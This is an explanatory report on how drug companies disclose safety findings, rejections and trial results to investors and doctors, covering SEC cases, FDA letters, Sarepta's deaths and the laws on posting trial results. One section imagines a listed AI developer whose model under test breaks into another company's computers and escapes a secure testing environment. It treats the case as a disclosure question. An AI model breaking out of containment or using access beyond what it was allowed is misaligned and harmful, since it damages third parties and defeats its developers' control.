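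In 2024, Cassava Sciences paid $40 million to settle SEC claims over a phase 2 trial of an Alzheimer's drug, without admitting or denying them. The company had announced that patients' memory improved. The SEC alleged that the full data showed no measurable improvement in the type of memory concerned, and that an executive had removed 40% of the participants from the analysis after learning which of them had received the drug.

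In both cases the company had published results and exaggerated how well a drug worked, so neither shows that the SEC would punish a company for staying silent about harm. Prosecutors have used drug law to punish that kind of silence. *Predictable Materiality* (Cohen, Cormier and Davar, 2013) cites the case against GlaxoSmithKline, which had promoted its antidepressant Paxil to doctors for use in children without disclosing safety problems that its own studies had found. The company paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle this and several other matters. In a similar case, Abbott Laboratories admitted that it had failed to tell doctors what its internal studies had shown about the limits to the safety and effectiveness of Depakote, an epilepsy drug.

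Drug companies also have to satisfy both the SEC and the FDA with the same announcement. Cohen and colleagues point out that the FDA has sent warning letters about press releases it considered misleading on safety or effectiveness, even when a company may have issued them to comply with securities law. They asked both agencies for clearer rules, because a result can be immaterial to investors and still matter to a doctor.

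### If quarterly reports become half-yearly

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. The proposal drew more than 200,000 comment letters, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) found that about 99% of the individually written letters opposed it. SEC chair Paul Atkins replied that the rule would give companies a choice and wouldn't abolish quarterly reports. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of professors thought the SEC had understated the rule's harms.

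Under the proposal, the migraine company could publish its half-yearly report in August and no other regular report until its annual report the following March. It would have more than six months, instead of less than three, to put the liver failures in a regular report. The SEC names biotechnology companies without revenue as likely users of the option, since their investors care more about trials than about quarterly accounts.

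Governance Intelligence's *Disclosure shake SEC proposes six monthly reporting regime* quotes a warning that a company could use the choice to delay bad financial news, by cancelling its first-quarter report as late as 40 days before it was due. The SEC acknowledges that less frequent reports would leave insiders knowing more than other investors for longer.

Dropping the quarterly reporting requirement would probably have a modest effect on the disclosure of safety findings. Form 8-K, Regulation Fair Disclosure and Rule 10b-5 would stay in force, and many companies might keep reporting quarterly by choice. After the UK dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped by the end of 2015. For companies that did stop, losing the quarterly calls with analysts might matter more than losing the reports.

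### An AI incident at a listed developer

Suppose a listed AI developer discovers that a model it was testing has broken into another company's computers. The lawyer would again first ask whether the incident is material to investors. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so even a serious incident might not be material. The same incident would more likely be material at Anthropic, which sells little besides access to its models.

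Form 8-K has no heading for AI incidents. Its heading for cyber incidents covers unauthorised activity on or through a company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. If an AI model broke into a listed company's systems, that company might have to report the break-in, but the model's developer might not, unless the model had also compromised the developer's systems. A dangerous-capability finding from an ordinary test would not trigger a report. Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* describes an analysis of more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI between 2022 and 2025. About two-thirds of the disclosures were positive, and most of the filings came under a voluntary heading. Model failures and changes to safeguards were under-represented.

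The ban on half-truths may matter more, because AI developers talk about safety so much. A statement that a company tests its models in secure, isolated environments could become misleading once a model has escaped from one. So could a warning that incidents might happen, if one already has. Google discovered in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then stated in two quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead people when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million.

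Anthropic also faces the stricter rule on share offerings. If its prospectus of November 2026 left out an incident it had to include, people who bought the new shares could sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. OpenAI, which is unlisted, doesn't file quarterly reports or 8-Ks, but Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so OpenAI must not mislead the investors it is raising money from.

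State laws create another record that can be compared with what companies tell investors. California requires large AI developers to report a *critical safety incident*, the law's term for certain serious AI events, within 15 days. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, starting in January 2027, and the state will also require confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. Pao, Brien and Quinn warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that shareholders could use such documents to show that a company knew its public statements were wrong.

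The main example is Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full story came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims go ahead after comparing the regulatory record with what Cruise had told the public. The court let investors sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could check the description against it. It didn't let them sue over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was in the car.

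A developer can avoid such contradictions by promptly telling investors what it has told the state, or by making fewer statements to investors that anyone could check. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend coordinating what a company says to each audience. They also suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public statements and reviewing words such as "all" and "fully", and they note that courts often treat general claims about safety as mere promotion. If developers follow this advice, the state laws could make their statements to investors more consistent but less informative.

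## What drug companies tell investors about rejections and deaths

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why, and the company decides what to tell investors. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept the letter confidential unless it later approved the drug, so outsiders could rarely check the company's account against it. FDA staff, who had access to the letters, compared 61 of them with the press releases that followed in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015).

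### What 61 press releases should have covered

The letters date from August 2008 to June 2013, and the researchers used only the first letter on each application (Rapaport, 2015, *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*). They looked for announcements on company websites, through search engines and in the SEC's database of filings (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015, *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections*). They then split each letter and press release into separate statements, which they sorted into 7 subject areas and 64 narrower topics. In an example from Gaffney (2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*), a letter that calls a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured contains three statements, and a press release that mentions only the manufacturing matches one of them.

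Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18%). Of the 50 press releases they did issue, 13 matched nothing in the letter (26% of the press releases, or 21% of the letters). In total, companies announced none of the FDA's reasons in a press release after 24 of the 61 rejections. The letters contained about 11 statements each on average, and the median press release matched one.

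| Subject of the FDA's statement | Statements in the letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Everything else, such as manufacturing | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Total | 687 | 93 (14%) |

On these figures, companies say very little about any of the FDA's objections, and they leave out safety problems about as often as other problems.

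Individual omissions can still be serious. Seven letters reported that patients who took the drug had died at a higher rate than those who didn't, and only one company mentioned this in its press release. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) points out that nobody outside the FDA and the companies could tell which drugs these were, because the letters were confidential. A higher death rate in a trial can be due to chance, but doctors running other trials of the same drug would presumably want to know about it.

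Companies were most open about requests for new trials. In 32 letters the FDA asked for another trial to test safety or effectiveness, and 19 companies (59%) disclosed the request. Clinical Informatics News suggests they disclosed it because a new trial makes a rejection look like a delay with a clear way forward. The 13 omissions may have cost investors the most, since a phase 3 trial can take up to four years.

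Peter Lurie, the lead researcher, said that what companies did state in their press releases was "typically accurate", according to Managed Healthcare Executive. But only a minority of the releases made clear that the company couldn't start selling the drug. Under the half-truth rule, an accurate press release can still be unlawful if the reasons it leaves out make it misleading, but nobody could apply that test without seeing the letter.

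### What the comparison leaves open

FDA staff did all the coding, and the agency had wanted to publish the letters since at least 2010, so the coders weren't disinterested. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, called the paper closer to advocacy than to an unbiased review. They write for a blog on FDA law with an industry readership, so they weren't disinterested either, but they rightly object that the paper doesn't report how many of the FDA's reasons were material. In a simple count of statements, a gap in the data on a drug's shelf life counts as much as an excess of deaths. A company that told investors the one reason serious enough to end the drug's chances of approval, but left out ten minor ones, would be counted as disclosing only 9% of the reasons.

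Karst and Torrente also complain that the paper doesn't give the number of companies that had to report to the SEC. After 33 of the letters, the company mentioned the rejection in both a press release and an SEC filing, so at least those 33 letters, more than half of the total, went to companies that file with the SEC, as listed companies do. In seven of those cases, the filing contained more of the FDA's reasons than the press release did, so investors who read only press releases missed some of the available reasons. Rapaport reports that listed companies were more likely to issue a press release, and that their press releases matched more of the FDA's letter.

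Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues at the FDA properly counted both listed and unlisted companies in a later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021). They examined a rejection that comes earlier in the process. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA can refuse to review it because it is incomplete. Between 2008 and 2017, the agency sent 103 refuse-to-file letters about the applications studied.

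| Company | Letters received | Letters the company disclosed | FDA's reasons disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the US | 42 | 14 (33%) | 20 of 194 (10%) |
| Unlisted | 35 | 1 (3%) | 5 of 273 (2%) |
| Foreign, not traded in the US | 26 | 1 (4%) | 10 of 177 (6%) |

The one unlisted company that disclosed its letter did so in an SEC filing, because it was about to list its shares. Companies that disclosed a letter took a median of five days. The FDA posted 29 of the letters after approving the drugs, typically almost three years after sending them. By July 2019, 66 of the 103 letters were still unknown to the public.

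Listed companies disclosed far more rejection letters than unlisted ones, the opposite of what we would expect if stock markets made companies hide rejections. Even so, listed companies left two thirds of their letters undisclosed. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't adjust for other differences between the companies. They also searched for public announcements, so they would have missed an unlisted company telling its few investors by phone. Companies with fewer than about 1,250 employees disclosed 11 of their 51 letters, while larger ones disclosed 5 of 51. That fits the materiality rule, since one refused application matters more to a small company.

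### The FDA starts publishing its letters

The simplest remedy for selective press releases is to publish the rejection letter. The European Medicines Agency already has to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug. In the US, companies were always free to release their letters, but The BMJ (2015) noted that none of the companies in the 2015 study did.

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. It cited the 2015 study and accused companies of often misrepresenting its decisions, a harsher charge than Lurie's "incomplete". It also said companies had avoided mentioning 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness when they announced a rejection. That figure appears to include rejections companies never announced, so the share missing from actual announcements would be somewhat lower.

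This first batch contained little news. All the letters concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, and only 22 had not already been published, according to Florence, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters*. The bigger change came in September 2025, when the FDA released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. It would black out trade secrets and personal details, but not the company's name. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) found that the agency often blacked out much of the detail about manufacturing, but rather less about problems in the clinical trials. Readers could therefore see most of what the FDA thought about safety.

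Prompt publication counters selective disclosure in two ways. Investors no longer have to guess whether a silent company has received a rejection, and in Dye's model that doubt protects silent companies. Also, a company that leaves out the worst reason for a rejection can hide it from investors for only days, when before it might have hidden it for years.

The FDA said it wanted investors to get the full story. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* quotes experts who question whether helping investors is the FDA's job. A rejection letter also gives only the FDA's side. Florence and colleagues quote the chief executive of a gene therapy company who said the FDA's reviewers had never raised the issues in its letter during earlier discussions. Publishing the letters lets investors see the FDA's reasons, but they still need the company's account to judge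 whether the company should have expected them.

### A doubtful legal basis

The FDA may lack the power to do this under its own regulations. Florence and colleagues explain that the agency can't acknowledge that an unapproved application exists unless someone has already disclosed it. Listed companies usually announce their applications, so the FDA can usually acknowledge them. But the regulations also forbid it to release data from an application before approval. The commissioner may release only a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, and only for public consideration of a specific pending issue.

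The FDA responds that a company owns its data but not the thinking of the agency's reviewers. Industry lawyers are unconvinced. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) predicted an eventual court challenge. RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at the same firm, argued in June 2026 that releasing the letters violated the agency's regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. Lurie and colleagues had themselves written in 2015 that publishing the letters would probably require new regulations.

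Under the rule about acknowledging applications, the FDA has weaker grounds for publishing a rejection if the company never announced that it had applied. Florence and colleagues expect companies to take this into account when they decide what to announce. A listed company with one drug can hardly hide its application from investors, but an unlisted company can. The policy may therefore reveal the least about unlisted companies, which already disclose less than listed ones.

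### What lawyers advise

Securities lawyers often tell companies to say as little as possible between reports, but they now tend to advise saying more about rejections. The law firm Debevoise advises companies to assume that the FDA will publish any rejection letter they receive, and to write every public statement with that in mind. Because announcing the rejection alone may not be enough, the firm suggests that companies consider describing the kinds of problem the FDA raised, what they plan to do next and where they disagree. It also advises them to check past statements against old letters, which the FDA may publish too.

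Florence and colleagues describe what could happen to a company that doesn't follow this kind of advice. It announces a rejection in vague terms, its shares fall and shareholders sue. Then the FDA publishes the rejection letter, the shares fall again and the company faces a second lawsuit. If the FDA didn't publish the letter, the reasons the company left out might never reach a court.

Despite this advice, there is no good evidence yet that companies' announcements have become fuller. The figures the FDA quotes come from letters sent between 2008 and 2013. Someone could now repeat the 2015 comparison using the published letters, without needing access to the FDA's files, to see whether companies have disclosed more than 14% of the reasons since September 2025.

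### Whether the practice lasted

The FDA did not reliably keep up its real-time release of drug rejection letters. On 20 April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to give companies advance notice and a chance to propose redactions. The agency stopped posting new letters that month, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column in Life Science Leader. It confirmed the pause only in July and resumed posting days later, the column reports. On 10 July, *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reported that recent rejections had no published letter. Investors and analysts had broadly welcomed the letters, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026).

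The FDA tried to strengthen the legal basis for publishing its letters. It asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the safety and effectiveness problems in them, and it planned a new regulation (RAPS, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). But on 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, resigned in May. His acting successor resigned effective 4 December, and HHS named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper (2026), *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

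Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, had favoured publishing the letters. After leaving office, he said the real obstacle had been the number of staff needed to redact them, not objections from industry, according to Life Science Leader.

The pauses also make the policy's effect harder to measure. A company rejected in May 2026 couldn't know whether the FDA would post its letter the following week, so a cautious one would have written its press release as if the letter would appear. Comparing announcements made while the FDA was posting letters with those made while it wasn't could therefore understate the policy's effect.

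### Sarepta's three deaths

The FDA issues these letters only after deciding on an application. When a patient dies in a trial, the company reports the death to the FDA, but the agency usually has no comparable document to publish. So investors depend much more on what the company chooses to announce about a death.

Sarepta itself announced the deaths of the two boys who had received Elevidys. It disclosed the first on 18 March, and its shares fell 27% that day. It disclosed the second on Sunday 15 June, along with a halt to shipments for patients who can no longer walk, and the shares fell 42% the next day. Four days later, on 20 June, it told the FDA that the man in the SRP-9004 trial was in a life-threatening condition. Sarepta's managers therefore had to decide what to say about him soon after seeing how far the shares could fall when the company announced a death.

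Sarepta's restructuring announcement of 16 July left out the man's death but included other bad news. The company was cutting about 500 jobs, more than a third of its workforce, and Elevidys would carry the FDA's strongest type of warning, about liver failure. The announcement bundled this news with expected savings of about $400 million a year. The shares rose by almost 20%, though nobody can tell how investors would have reacted to the warning alone. Investors could still assess the bundled warning for themselves, but not the omitted death, which they hadn't heard about.

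Douglas Ingram's defence, that the death was neither material nor central to the call, is stronger than it may sound. Seriously ill people die during many trials, and a company that announced every death would send investors a great many notices, most of them about deaths that had nothing to do with its drugs. This man had a different disease from the boys, and Sarepta was abandoning the therapy he had received.

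But the man died of liver failure, like the two boys, after receiving a therapy that used the same virus as Elevidys. Even a modest chance that his death would affect sales of Elevidys, Sarepta's best-selling product, could have been material under the test in *Basic*. The FDA evidently saw a connection, because on 18 July it asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, then agreed on 21 July, and a week later the agency said that shipments could resume for patients who can walk. Investors couldn't have foreseen all of this on 16 July, but a third death from liver failure would surely have changed how they weighed the risk.

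One could also argue that the announcement was a half-truth, because Sarepta told investors it was dropping SRP-9004 without mentioning that a patient had died after receiving it. The company can reply that it had other reasons for the decision and gave them.

Shareholders had already sued Sarepta in federal court in New York in late June, alleging it had misled them about the safety of Elevidys over the previous two years. They filed three weeks before the third death became public, so their original complaint couldn't have concerned Sarepta's silence in July.

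A lawsuit over that silence might cover only one day's share purchases. Sarepta had no general duty to tell investors about the death on 3 July, so unless something it said earlier was misleading, the case would have to start from the announcement on 16 July. BioCentury broke the story the following evening, so the investors with the clearest claim are those who bought on 17 July. They had lost about a third of their money by midday on the 18th, but one day of trading limits their number. The damages a company risks depend on how many people buy its shares while it is misleading them, so the threat of a lawsuit discourages two years of concealment much more than two weeks of it.

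## Trial results posted late or never, and the laws that require posting

Companies write press releases about trials mainly for investors. Doctors rely more on medical journals and on the results that sponsors (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for trials) post on registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov. For decades, good results reached doctors far more often than bad ones. Antidepressant trials provide the clearest measure of the difference.

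### The missing half of the antidepressant trials

Companies have to tell the FDA in advance how they will judge a trial's success and later submit the results, so the agency's reviews cover trials that never appeared in a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these reviews in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they couldn't find one.

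| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have concluded that 94% of the trials succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. The drugs worked better than a placebo, but the published articles overstated their advantage by about a third.

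In the 11 articles that made a disappointing trial look like a success, the planned main result wasn't statistically significant, so the articles presented a better result as if it were the main one. Nine left out the planned result altogether.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had turned them down. They also studied whether the drugs worked, not whether the drugs caused harm. But the two are connected, because side effects are harder to justify when a drug does little good.

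### Doctors hear after investors

Among trial results that reach a journal, bad ones take longer to get there. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, a study of 785 trials, found that the median time from completion to publication was 2.1 years for positive trials and 3.2 years for negative ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of sponsor, so it can't be explained simply by companies publishing more slowly and running more of the failed trials.

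*Delays in the publication of important clinical trial findings in oncology* (Qunaj, Jain and colleagues, 2018) examined 100 press releases from 2011 to 2016 in which eight large drug companies announced the results of phase 3 cancer trials. It measured the time from each press release until the results appeared in a journal or in full on ClinicalTrials.gov. The median was 272 days for positive findings and 407 days for negative ones. Only 31 of the press releases gave the size of the effect, so in most cases doctors had little information about it until the full results appeared.

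The theory that companies delay bad results to protect their share prices doesn't easily explain the delay in Qunaj's sample. The companies had already told the market that the trial had failed, and the share price had presumably already fallen, yet the negative results still took 135 days longer to reach doctors. Journals may have been less interested in them, or researchers may have put off writing them up. A company might also have wanted to keep doctors from reading the details, to protect sales. The study can't separate these explanations, and it leaves out results that companies never announced.

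In some cases internal documents show that the delay was deliberate. Parke-Davis and its later owner Pfizer sold Neurontin, an epilepsy drug they also tested for pain. One pain trial ended in November 2001, and the internal report, dated March 2003, showed no significant benefit. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* reproduces an email in which someone assumed that the company would want to "maximize the time interval" between publishing this trial and another failed one. In the disclosure models, companies prefer to release bad news at the same time as other companies. In medical journals, it can make sense for a company to space out its failures, since a doctor who reads of two in a month is more likely to see a pattern than one who reads of them two years apart.

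### The Paxil lawsuit

Paxil, one of the 12 antidepressants in Turner's study, was made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a listed British company. The FDA had approved it for depression only in adults, but US doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. In 2002 they wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents.

GSK had tested the drug in this age group. In one trial, Study 329, adolescents on Paxil improved by 10.7 points on a depression scale and those on a placebo by 9.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those on Paxil also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A 2001 journal article nevertheless described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated.

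In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud. According to PBS NewsHour's *Paxil Maker Sued for Withholding Negative Studies of Drug* (2004), Spitzer accused the company of suppressing four studies that failed to show a benefit in young patients and suggested a possible increase in suicidal thinking and acts. The suit quoted a 1998 internal document about managing the release of data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* reported that no one had previously sued on the grounds that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

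GSK replied that the document did not reflect its position, and that it had given all the studies to the FDA and other regulators and made them public at medical meetings, in journals and in letters to doctors. Even if GSK did give regulators all the studies, that would only mean that regulators had the evidence. Turner's study later showed how little of what the FDA knew about antidepressants was in the journals.

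Eight days after the suit, GSK posted the full results of its Paxil trials in children and adolescents. The company settled in August for $2.5 million, still calling the accusations "unfounded", according to *Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (2004). Spitzer estimated that GSK had earned $55 million from young people's Paxil prescriptions in 2002, so the settlement was less than 5% of that revenue.

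The settlement's other, more important terms required GSK to keep an online register of its trials for ten years, with summaries of their results and side effects. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) called it the first comprehensive register in the industry. It covered trials completed since GSK's creation in December 2000, and older ones if they were "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment", according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*. The standard was therefore what would matter to a doctor, rather than what would matter to a reasonable investor, as in securities law. Results that bore on two million prescriptions would meet it, however little those prescriptions added to GSK's profits.

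The settlement required GSK to post results within ten months after a drug first went on sale, according to *New standard of disclosure set* (Kondro, 2004). This left one large gap, because the deadline never arrived for drugs that never went on sale.

### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

In the same year the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. From 2005 a sponsor had to register a trial when it began if it wanted to publish the results in those journals. Nobody knows at that stage how a trial will turn out, so a company that wants to be able to publish its successes has to register its failures too.

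The US government had opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few sponsors used it until the editors stepped in. Within about five months of the new rule taking effect, the number of registered trials rose by 73%, and new registrations rose from around 30 a week to 220. The editors had no legal power over sponsors, but their control over publication, which sponsors wanted, seems to have been enough.

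Registration doesn't reveal results, but in Dye's model it should lower the withholding threshold.

### The duty to post results

Congress added the duty to post results in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). The act covers phase 2 and later trials of products that the FDA regulates. The sponsor must register the trial and post a summary of its results, generally within one year of the *primary completion date*, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. A sponsor can sometimes wait up to two more years, for example if it is seeking approval for a new use of the drug.

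The law originally had the same kind of gap as GSK's settlement, because it didn't require companies to post results for drugs that the FDA had never approved. A company that dropped a drug after it injured patients in phase 2 could legally keep the results to itself. Other companies might then test similar drugs on new patients without knowing about the injuries.

A regulation called the Final Rule closed this gap for trials with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017. Sponsors now have to post results whether or not the FDA has approved the drug. They must also give details of any deaths and post the full trial plan and statistical analysis plan. Readers can use these to check whether the result a journal article highlights is the one the researchers set out to measure.

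Phase 1 trials remain exempt, so this law would not have required Sarepta to post the results of its phase 1 trial of SRP-9004, in which a patient died.

The European Union has had a similar requirement since 2014. Sponsors must post a summary within a year of a trial's end, or within six months if the trial included children. A regulation that took effect in January 2022 keeps the one-year deadline, also requires a plain-language summary, and leaves penalties to member countries.

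In the US, a sponsor that misses the deadline can lose federal research grants and be fined $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. Share prices fall by an average of 2% after a failed trial, which would cost shareholders of a $1 billion company about $20 million. Posting late usually only postpones that loss, but the company may avoid it permanently if it has abandoned the drug and nobody is asking about it.

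The government has hardly used the fines. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, when it gave Acceleron Pharma, a listed company, 30 days to post its results. By January 2022 the FDA could have charged more than $5 billion in fines but had collected none, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

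### Who posts and who doesn't

In the early years, sponsors missed the deadline for most trials. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Sponsors had posted results within a year for 13% of them. Compliance improved after the Final Rule, but *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) still found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials.

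Companies did better than universities, hospitals and government agencies in both studies. The same was true in Europe, according to *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018), which checked 7,274 trials. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial database that records when results first became public, so its figures are higher than counts of registry entries alone.

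| What the researchers counted | Company trials | Other trials |
|---|---|---|
| US trials ending 2008–2012, results posted within a year (Anderson) | 17% | 8% for the National Institutes of Health, 6% for the rest |
| Phase 2 trials ending 2010–2016, results public within two years (Cunningham) | 68% | about 20% |
| Phase 2 trials ending 2017–2019, results public within two years (Cunningham) | 78% | about 60% |
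| EU trials due by early 2018, results ever posted (Goldacre) | 68% | 11% |

Universities have no share price, yet they left more trial results unreported than companies did, so much of the failure to report must have other causes. Many academic researchers have no staff to fill in registry forms and little to gain from doing it. The comparison doesn't rule out a stock market effect, though, because the company figures combine listed and unlisted firms, and large drug companies have whole departments for this kind of paperwork.

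The legal gap also affected companies more than universities. From a sample of the trials, Anderson and colleagues estimated that companies had no legal duty to post results for 45% of their trials, mostly because of the exemptions for drugs still awaiting approval. The figure for other trials was less than 10%. Many of the companies with late or missing results in the early counts were therefore obeying the law.

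Cancer trial results also seem to come late, even though cancer patients have particular reason to want them quickly. Healio's *Results from nearly half of oncology trials unreported within 3 years* (2023) describes a review by Jennifer Kao and colleagues, who searched three of the main places where results appear. About two thirds of the trials had no results in any of them after one year, and nearly half had none after three.

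### Did the rules bring out the bad results?

A law could raise the number of posted results without helping much if sponsors just posted more successful trials. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the phase 2 company trials by outcome.

| Results public within two years | Trials ending 2010–2016 | Trials ending 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |

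The gap between good and bad results shrank from 25 percentage points to 17. After the Final Rule, a company whose trial had failed was still about three times as likely to be silent after two years as one whose trial had succeeded. These percentages are rougher than the overall totals because the "unsuccessful" group includes inconclusive trials and those that stopped early, and because a trial is presumably hard to classify when its sponsor has said nothing.

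The timing is good evidence that the rule caused the change. For the first year after a trial ended, companies released results at much the same pace as before 2017. Releases then jumped at the one-year deadline, largely because companies posted results from failed trials. Capkun's team saw a similar peak under the original law. In both cases, companies evidently responded to the deadline but didn't release bad results much before it.

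Journal reporting has also improved. In their 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) as not positive, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. The journals' exaggeration of how well the drugs worked also fell by half.

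Eight of the 15 trials were still not properly reported. Two appeared only in a combined article that used a different statistical method and reported a positive result. The other six were never published, and five of those tested the same drug, vilazodone. If one company's decision can account for five of the 15 trials, the change from 11% to 47% is much less certain than it looks.

Eight of the 30 trials in the study have no registry number, and all six unpublished trials are among those eight. The companies published all 22 registered trials in some form, including the two in the misleading combined article. We would expect this pattern if registration makes a trial harder to hide. But the unregistered trials were probably older, and the companies may have published more of the later ones for other reasons, such as lawsuits and bad publicity.

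Turner and colleagues caution that they again looked only at whether the drugs worked, so their findings don't show that the reporting of side effects improved as much.

### Fear of rivals

Kao found that the approval of a promising rival drug made companies less likely to report their trial results, whether their own projects were weak or strong. Companies in crowded markets reported less about both kinds of project, and took longer to report the results they did release. They also designed trials so that competitors would learn less from them. Embarrassment alone can't explain this, because it would give companies no reason to hide good results.

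A published result may show a competitor which dose works or which patients respond. It may also help the competitor overturn a patent, since an invention has to be new when the inventor applies for one. Kao found that companies delayed results in a way that protected their future patents. She estimates that without the effect of competition, sponsors would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials.

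She also found that competition reduced reporting more in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Universities also compete, but for credit, which they generally earn by publishing. That would suggest two separate problems: university researchers often neglect to post results because it brings them little reward, while companies sometimes have a reason to keep quiet. Forcing companies to post takes away something valuable to them, and economists have tried to measure how they respond.

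### Wasted trials or lost drugs

Suppose two companies are each considering a trial of a similar drug. A trial costs 20 and has a 30% chance of success. Success would be worth 100, so running the trial now is worth 30 − 20 = 10 on average. Assume that either both drugs work or neither does, and that the market has room for both.

One company could wait for the other to run its trial first. If it will see the other's result, it can skip its own trial after a failure and run it after a success, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. Subtracting 10% for the delay leaves 21.6, about twice the value of starting now. If the other company will keep its result secret, waiting is worth only 9, so both companies start immediately.

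This is a simple case of the model in Cunningham and colleagues. Compulsory posting makes waiting more attractive. When one company waits, the two together gain 31.6 instead of 20, because they don't pay for the same failure twice. But if the drug works, patients get the second version later, and if each company waits for the other, they may get neither for some time. With these numbers, one company's wait does more harm than good only if a successful drug is worth about 390 or more to patients, nearly four times what its maker earns from it, as some drugs surely are.

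Companies developed drugs more slowly after 2017. The median length of a phase 2 trial rose from around 700 days to around 900. Before the Final Rule, almost 70% of phase 1 trials led to another trial of the same drug within a year, and afterwards fewer than half did. Phase 2 cancer trials that had been running for two years had about eight active hospitals and clinics before the rule and fewer than four after it.

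Such a slowdown could have had many causes, including rising costs. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to think posting caused it. First, universities and other non-company sponsors also had to post more, and did, but their trials slowed little if at all. Universities are an imperfect comparison, though, because they differ from companies in many other ways. Second, after 2017 companies held back more when many trials of related drugs had ended but not yet reported, which is when waiting would teach them the most. The pattern also remained when the researchers excluded data from after March 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain it.

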